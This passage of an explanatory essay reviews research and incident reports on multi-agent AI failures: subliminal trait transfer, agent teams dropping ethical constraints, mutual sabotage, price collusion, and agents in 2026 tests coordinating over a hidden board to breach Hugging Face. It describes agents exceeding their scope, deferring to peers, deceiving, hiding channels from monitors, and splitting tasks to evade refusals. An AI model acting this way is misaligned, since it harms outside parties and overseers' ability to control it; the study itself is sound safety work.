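A filter can identify and remove stories about evil computers by their content. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the experiments described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, when asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

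One explanation is that a model's weights link unrelated outputs, so a change that makes certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. Other researchers found that the effect disappeared when they left out of the student's training the places in the lists where teacher and student would have predicted different numbers.

Nief and colleagues found that the method of fine-tuning matters a great deal. LoRA, a cheap and common method, leaves a model's original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a small addition:

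$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training roughly 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the main experiments, the trait transferred best at an intermediate rank and weakly at very low or very high ones. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared.

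The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one set of experiments, the teacher model favored wolves, and the student was a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning with Qwen's usual system prompt, 50.4% did when the researchers tested it with the same prompt, but only about 13% did when they left the system prompt empty. A tester who used a different prompt could easily have missed the change.

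Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA. This fits their experiments, which used models with public weights. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is uncertain whether the same explanation applies there. Nief and colleagues also mostly tested preferences for animals, with a few experiments on trees and bands, so their results are weak evidence about whether dangerous behaviour could spread this way. They also tested only fine-tuning, not pre-training on the web.

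Anyone can compare a company's new model with its old one and notice a loss of variety or a strange preference. Tracing such a change to model-generated text in the training data is much harder, because companies rarely publish that data in full. Independent researchers can train small models on data they control, as Tice and colleagues did, but each of those models took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

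A developer can weaken all three effects in its own models. To guard against collapse, it can keep archives of text from before language models became common, which Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading companies already have. It can add examples of good AI to counter stories about bad AI. If it trains on data from another model, it can record which model produced the data and under what instructions, then test the new model with the same system prompt used in training. But no developer controls what other companies' models add to the web. A company that publishes large amounts of unlabelled generated text makes it harder for everyone else to find human writing, and it suffers only part of the harm.

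## Teams of AI agents that behave worse than single agents

Companies increasingly give large jobs to teams of AI agents. One agent might plan the work while others write code or search the web, and each reads what the others produce. Much of each agent's environment is therefore other agents, often copies of the same model. Testing a single agent predicts the team's behavior only if alignment composes, meaning that a group of aligned agents is itself aligned.

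In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, compared single agents with what they call AI organisations, which are teams of agents that have different roles, send each other messages and work towards a common goal. They gave both the same 12 tasks and ran both on the same model. They tested three of Anthropic's Claude models and two of OpenAI's GPT models, but their main results come from Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. Organisations of Opus 4.1 agents served business goals better than single agents did, but followed Anthropic's specification less closely.

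### A consultancy and a software team

Ten of the tasks imitate a consultancy. A client asks for a proposal, and the agents discuss it by email. Managers, specialists and interns contribute, and a communication director writes the final version. Each request creates a temptation that has already got a real company into trouble with a US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable customers often include lower-income households and minority communities, who refinance their loans or pay late fees. (The lender Countrywide once paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.)

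A team of agents with assigned roles might behave differently from a single agent just because of the role-playing. Shen and colleagues therefore gave the single agent a list of the same roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

Seven language models from several companies then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on two rubrics. The business rubric came from consulting competitions and covered qualities such as originality, cost savings and speed. The ethics rubric came from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and covered criteria such as avoiding discrimination and respecting privacy. Shen and colleagues treat the ethics score as a measure of adherence to the developer's specification and do not claim that it determines what is ethical.

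The other two tasks are for a software team, in which a project manager divides the work among coding agents. The researchers can score these tasks without a judge by running the finished program on new data. One program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as a discharge, so the program can save money by missing cases. The other program recommends 50 news articles. Its business score depends on total views and its ethics score on the share of misinformation. The researchers gave false articles higher expected view counts, so no program could get the best score on both.

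On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than organisations. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and the graders treated refusals as close to perfect behaviour. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Single agents that wrote the requested proposal averaged 5.75 out of 7, which puts the organisations at about 3.5.

The lending task produced one of the widest gaps between the single agent and the organisation. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. In one run, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested financial education and clearer fees. In another, the organisation proposed finding customers through low-income zip codes, selling them loans with 18-month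 refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend these practices to regulators.

Language models might give high ethics scores to cautious wording, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the language models gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap is smaller in the human ratings but still large. However, each proposal had only one paid, non-expert rater, and people and models agreed only moderately about individual proposals (rank correlation 0.57).

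A refusal is not always the best outcome, because it scores perfectly for ethics but doesn't help a bank that may have legitimate reasons for wanting higher profits. Some AI organisations found proposals with a high ethics score and a middling business score, which a responsible client might prefer to anything the single agents wrote.

### How a team loses a constraint

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that dividing a task could hide what was wrong with it. An agent that reads the bank's whole request can recognise predatory lending, but one asked only to project revenue or search the web has nothing obvious to object to. The usual test gives a model the whole request, so it doesn't cover the narrower tasks the model will receive in a team.

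In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation for the program that listed minimising misinformation among its goals. Another agent wrote the code that ranked the articles. If $m$ is an article's misinformation score and $c$ is the program's confidence in its analysis, the code ranked articles by

$$0.7m + 0.3c,$$

which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Of the 50 recommended articles, 88% were misinformation. A single agent given the same task used

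$$e\,(1 - 0.7m),$$

where $e$ is the article's expected engagement, and ended up with 20%.

In an invented example, a false article has $e = 0.9$ and $m = 0.9$, a true one has $e = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, and both have $c = 0.9$. The single agent's formula gives the false article 0.33 and the true one 0.47, so the true one comes first. The team's formula gives the false article 0.90 and the true one 0.34, so the false one comes first.

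The team's program also got more views (4.1 million versus 2.7 million), although its formula does not include engagement, probably because false articles were more popular in the data. The formula would be sensible for choosing which articles a moderator should check first, so the agent may have misunderstood the purpose of the ranking. Either way, no agent on the team compared the code with the documentation.

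As a safeguard, a second agent on the software team had to approve each piece of work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. In another run, a coding agent with no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximised it and asked another agent for approval. That agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

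Objections were little more effective in the consultancy. Agents that ignored the ethical side of a request often ignored emails from agents that raised it, and when an agent refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it. Some agents noticed a problem but only added a caveat to the harmful plan. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to helpfulness, because a model that has learned to accommodate users also accommodates other agents.

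How a team handles objections can matter more than how often its agents object. Suppose each agent refuses a bad request with probability $r$, independently of the others. If one refusal is enough to stop a team of $n$ agents, the team goes ahead with probability $(1-r)^n$. If the others can carry on without whoever refuses, the team stops only when everyone refuses, so it goes ahead with probability $1-r^n$. The consultancy was closer to this second case. With five agents and $r = 0.5$, the first team goes ahead 3% of the time, the second 97%, and a single agent 50%.

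Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a related failure in tasks with no ethical conflict. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running on the other models. When groups chose wrongly, the agents had either kept the decisive fact to themselves or given way to the apparent consensus.

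Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter would help here but could do harm in other tasks. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which often lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An agent that believed every dissenter would do badly on this task.

Attackers can also divide a task on purpose. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other Claude agents, which got the campaign past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

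### Attempts to close the gap

Shen and colleagues report that simple review steps did not close the ethics gap, as one might expect from reviewers that approve whatever passes the tests. They also generated 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy, some with everyone reporting to a central agent and some with no hierarchy. No structure gave a clearly better combination of business performance and ethics. The agents' instructions mattered more than the structure. Adding a few agents told to ignore ethics lowered the ethics score without a matching gain in business performance.

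Anthropic had a similar experience when it asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. The results depended heavily on the model and little on whether the agents formed their own teams, received fixed roles or worked under a "CEO" agent. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mostly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes.

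The ethics gap was also smaller with a newer model. The table shows how far an organisation's average ethics score fell below a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | No significant change |

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 only three months after Opus 4.1. Shen and colleagues suspect that extra alignment training for agents explains the improvement, but could not test this. In the news task, single agents and organisations improved by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained. In the consultancy, the average gap was small, but a few proposals in the tasks about an election and a car plant had very low ethics scores, which would be a concern for a company that runs thousands of such jobs.

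The two OpenAI models showed no ethics gap between single agents and teams, but this isn't evidence that their alignment carries over to teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly for ethics even when it worked alone. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organisations were worse at the job.

It is also doubtful that the single Claude agents were fully aligned. The one that limited misinformation to 20% still broke the 5% limit in its instructions. So the experiments show that agents that behave well in the usual tests may not behave well in a team. This is a more practical concern for a developer than whether perfectly aligned agents can form a misaligned team, which the experiments do not show.

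The fix depends on whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it. A reviewer that approves code without checking it against the task's goals is arguably misaligned in a way that the single-agent tests failed to reveal. In that case, developers can train and test models on teamwork, and the results for Opus 4.5 suggest that models can improve quickly. But an agent can't be expected to respect a constraint it was never given. To fix that, developers could change the software so that it attaches the full list of constraints to every subtask and tests the finished product against the list.

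A company could also avoid the problem by using a single agent, but teams have advantages. When Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and share their findings on a forum, the team found 266 flaws. Separate agents found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. Much of the difference came from where they looked, since the separate agents had to stay within each project's core code. Within that code, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so a company that used only separate agents would have missed most of what the team found.

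### Agents with incompatible instructions

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate, as in Shen and colleagues' software team. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as when they are sellers in a market.

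Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning every agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict when the users want different things. Anthropic created this situation by giving three copies of a model access to the same Python program. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language and did not mention the other copies. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model, each lasting up to four hours.

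With every model, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another by interfering with their rivals' programs and access to the machine. They sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was still going on at the end.

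Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the successful trials, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and no hostile intent, apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some trials with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others, then later reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic observes that more capable models can take forceful action faster, and in a real company such action might do damage before the agents negotiate.

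A truce may not give the users what they want, either. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their own users' instructions. The agents had stopped fighting, but they had made a decision that belonged to their users.

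The setting is artificial because Anthropic gave the agents instructions they could not all carry out and enough power to lock each other out. But Anthropic took the idea from behaviour it had seen in real use, and two departments of one company could easily give agents conflicting orders. The company could limit the damage by telling agents about one another, restricting what each can change, and making them stop and ask when someone else undoes their work. No single owner can arrange all of this when the agents belong to different owners, which is one reason to consider common rules.

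### Agents that agree on prices

Anthropic tested for collusion with a standard pricing game from economics. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price, resold it and tried to maximise their own profits. Sellers can win customers by undercutting each other, so competition should push prices down towards the wholesale price. But when the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

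Anthropic then removed every way for the agents to communicate directly. They could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched those prices to the penny.

Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging a message. Suppose that three sellers pay 10 for a product, charge 15 and share 300 customers equally each round. Each earns 100 × 5 = 500 per round. If one seller cuts its price to 14.99, it gets all 300 customers and earns 1,497 that round. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, nobody earns anything afterwards. By the third round, the seller would have earned more (1,500) by keeping its price at 15. A seller that expects this response has a reason not to undercut the others, and the public board guarantees that they will notice if it does.

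A test of one agent would not reveal the problem, because matching a competitor's price is ordinary business. There is also no incriminating message for a monitor to find. But matching prices don't prove collusion, since sellers of identical goods also charge the same price under fierce competition. The important measure is how far the price stays above cost, which Anthropic did not report for the game without a private channel.

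Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives agents more ways to misbehave. Each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location and can email suppliers and the other agents. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the tactics of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview included lying about refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

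Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 identifies a likely cause. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting agents that tried to exploit it, but found that this training contributed to dishonesty and left it out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kinds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, so Anderson goes too far in writing that the bad behaviours disappeared. In one case, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing with competitors to raise them.

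The change seems to have had a downside. In Vending-Bench 2, each model runs its business without rival machines, starting with $500 and trying to have as much money as possible after a simulated year. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Final balance, high effort | Final balance, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

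Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high from other suppliers. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's weaker results to its being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs suspects that the result at maximum effort was especially poor because the extra reasoning filled up the model's context, so it had to summarise its earlier work more often and lost more of it.

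The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training. There are also signs that the improvement was fairly shallow. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it tended to cite the risk of punishment in its reasoning, whereas an older model, Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics. Opus 4.8 also often recognised that it was in a simulation, so its conduct is a weaker guide to what it would do with real customers. The setting may also encourage ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company, reports that the instructions for one Arena test threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

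Less than two weeks after Opus 4.8 came out, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the new Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. Developers have a commercial reason to keep trying to train shrewder agents, since few customers want one that falls for scams. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without encouraging dishonesty.

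### Copies that make the same mistake

Agents can also cause trouble together without cooperating or fighting. In one experiment, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number. With no way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Asking a busy queue again is reasonable for a single agent, but the queue stops working when every agent does it.

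People in the same position would probably have tried different things, such as waiting, complaining or going home. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they differ only in what they have read and in the software around them. When those are also similar, the copies tend to make similar choices, even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 out of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, several agents that were free to choose any subject gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

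Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of connecting many similar agents. A test of a single agent can measure how often it makes a mistake, but not whether its copies will make that mistake at the same time. Suppose that each of $n$ agents makes a harmful mistake with probability $p$, and that the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is $\rho$. The average number of mistakes is $np$ whatever the correlation, but the variance is

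$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

If 30 agents each have a 5% chance of making a mistake, an average of 1.5 agents will make one. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is 1.2, and the chance that ten or more make a mistake together is about one in a million. If they always act alike, the standard deviation is 6.5, and all 30 make a mistake together 5% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 between agents is enough to roughly double the standard deviation compared with independent agents.

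Correlated errors also weaken review. If each reviewer misses 10% of serious errors, three independent reviewers would all miss a given error 0.1% of the time, but three identical reviewers would all miss it 10% of the time. Anderson recommends always monitoring a group of agents with a different model from the one they run on, ideally one from a different family.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. It suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, such as how often to check a queue. That could prevent the flood of requests, but agents could also use the forum to agree on prices. They may use it for other purposes that nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they coordinated an attack on another company through a hidden message board.

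## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In their experiments, Anthropic and Shen et al. put the agents together on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to do either.

The test measured how well OpenAI's models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some run for days. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6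 Sol, which is publicly available.

The sandboxes shared one service, from which agents could install software. Agents could see traces of one another's activity there and leave traces of their own. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the service to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

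OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by the end of 13 July. On 11 July, about 20% of the agents active there were targeting Hugging Face when one of them reported a breakthrough. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period quickly joined in. They got into the company's internal systems and copied some private data. The attack faded on 12 July because many of the agents stopped running at once, probably for an outside reason. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

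### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

Many of the agents had a task that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the board.

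Agents on the board soon found a shortcut to the flag for any task. But some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, which says that a solution counts only if the agent used the specified flaw. They concluded that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in any other way. The published benchmark does work that way, but OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted it for full marks and stopped within hours.

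The mistake spread through the board. The agent that first made it passed its notes, including the claim about the strict scorer, to a new agent with the same task and much more time. The new agent handed out hundreds of assignments, most of them aimed at getting past a check that OpenAI had never put in place. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find information about the scorer. OpenAI notes that none of this could have improved their scores.

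Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the table lists the main ones.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
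| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is large. Most agents seem to have joined because they expected to learn something that would help them pass their tests.

### Following other agents

Deference to other agents was a less common reason for joining the attack, but it mattered when an agent had doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that its task did not allow this, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. A different agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

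Some agents also gave up their own chances for the group. Those that had seen the shortcut flag believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. Other agents used this belief to recruit them for experiments that would probably end their runs. One agent still had a very large budget and worried about losing it, but after others urged it on, it decided, "Sacrifice rational." Its false belief about the scorer made it easier to persuade.

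The same deference could restrain an agent. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent replied that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. The veto stopped only this tactic, and both agents remained part of the group that was attacking the company's computers.

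Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part at all because it judged what it saw on the board to be malicious. OpenAI writes that "some agents" withdrew and quotes two of them. By either account, refusals were rare, and the other agents carried on without those that refused, as also happened in Shen and colleagues' consultancies. No agent is known to have warned a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no way to report and didn't look for one.

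### Did contact make the agents worse?

A participation rate above 90% suggests that meeting the group changed the agents. Anderson thinks the public evidence supports this, since agents cited their peers as a reason to continue, but also offers another explanation. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have brought together the agents most willing to break the rules and given them an excuse.

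The participation rate can't show whether contact persuaded agents to attack or they were already willing. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of 10,000 agents find a board and 900 of those attack a company. All 900 might have been willing to attack alone if they had known how, while none of the agents that missed the board were willing. Or the 1,000 might have been typical agents, of which only 100 would have attacked alone, and contact persuaded the other 800. The board's records would show 90% participation in both cases.

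An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would pick agents at random, place them in a simulated network where they could do no harm, give them all the same technical information, and show the board to half of them. If the board only gathers agents that are already willing, about 9% of each half would attack. If contact persuades typical agents, about 90% of those shown the board would attack, compared with about 10% of the others.

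The evidence from July is mixed on whether the group influenced the agents' behavior. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents found the board, and nearly all the tasks discussed there were ones no model had solved, so these agents were not typical. Some agents had also broken rules without a group. In May, for example, an agent in training used access that did not belong to it to look for a missing file on Hugging Face. However, the agent that waited for a "GO" had already identified the reason not to proceed before a message changed its decision. This is direct evidence of influence, but it is a single example that OpenAI selected.

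The rise from 20% to over 90% on 11 July is harder to interpret. It followed a technical success, so the newcomers may have been responding more to the opportunity than to the presence of other agents. Contact between agents can also increase harm without making any of them more willing to cause it. The agents pooled their discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a very long time. If an experiment showed some agents the board without giving the others the same information, it could not separate the effect on willingness from the effect on ability.

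Existing records could also help, because agents often wrote down where they got an idea. Wijk and colleagues traced a harmless idea that arose at least twice, apparently independently, and then spread by imitation. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea. About eight hours after that, an agent inspected a mailbox on the board and wrote that it would adopt the convention.

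Someone could trace the decision to attack in the same way, by checking how many agents had considered it before they read about it. But agents may grow more reckless the longer they are stuck, whether or not they are in contact with other agents, so the fair comparison is with agents that spent as long on the same tasks and never found the board. Wijk and colleagues did not have that group, because OpenAI had selected most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. OpenAI also ran the agents that never found it, so it is in the best position to make the comparison.

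If behaviour spreads between agents, removing the agent that started it may not be enough. Anderson argues that groups of this kind will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help and has more reason to recruit. The July group is mixed evidence for this. Agents sought each other out when they were stuck, and some began to collect access and tools for the group's general use, but the group's main aim remained passing a test.

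### Training for teamwork

OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* instead attributes the attack to models resorting to misaligned strategies when their tasks were hard. Its explanation of how the models came to do this together begins with training.

OpenAI trains its models to divide a job among several agents, which exchange messages through an official tool. It had trained the internal model to collaborate in this way and to be persistent. When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own channel. OpenAI believes these agents had generalised from the authorised teamwork. The training then reinforced the behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the internal model, unauthorised communication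 stayed about as frequent overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

This could also explain the deference. An agent that learns to work under another agent learns to treat some messages from agents as orders, and it may not distinguish its coordinator from an unfamiliar agent on a message board. One OpenAI researcher suggested something similar to Wijk and colleagues, but investigating it was outside their remit.

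The agents' messages also became part of the environment in which OpenAI trained the model. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note on the shared service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the notes formed a message board. OpenAI says that it trained the internal model while that board existed. On 6 July, after heavy use by agents had caused an outage, the company replaced the service, which erased the board. Its security leaders had not understood what the board was. The model still retained what it had learned while the messages were there, and by 8 July agents had built a new board.

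The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not reported testing it by training a similar model without the teamwork and comparing the two. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to recognise a broken task and stop. Anderson warns that an agent that has learned to resist influence from others may hold on to its own goal more firmly and be harder to correct.

### The effect of the test conditions

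OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test with weaker safeguards than its products have. It turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and gave the agents short, generic instructions. OpenAI monitored agents' chains of thought in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations.

The conditions seem to have made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary results, using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. This fits Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument that behaviour depends on the model together with its setting. The July figures are therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents would do the same, but they do show what can happen inside a company,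 where tests with reduced safeguards are routine.

OpenAI says, in hindsight, that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

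### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from its last week. They therefore did not study the first message boards in training, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

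OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment for the work, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they acknowledge that they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

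The greatest weakness may be the analysis itself. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. They had no access to the internal model, so they could not test their explanations on it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently always as small experiments.

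These limits affect the message count less than other findings, because the count comes from a copy of the board itself. The investigators also traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The findings about the agents' motives and the rarity of refusals depend much more on what GPT-5.6 Sol detected. The account also depended on which transcripts the investigators could access. They had about 285 on their first two visits, and they substantially revised their account after OpenAI gave them a larger set.

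### The UK's test of Mythos 5

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

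Agents in separate runs again made contact through something they shared, this time the public internet. One agent left messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But in others the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed, so seemingly impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehaviour. AISI also can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were affecting real people. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so this case is much weaker evidence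 about how behaviour spreads than the July board is. But it shows that a second company's model will use what earlier agents leave behind. Anderson points out that if Anthropic trains its models for teamwork as OpenAI does, that training could explain both cases. If Anthropic doesn't, agents may be learning to seek each other out simply because it helps them finish tasks, which would be more worrying.

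### What tests of single agents could have forecast

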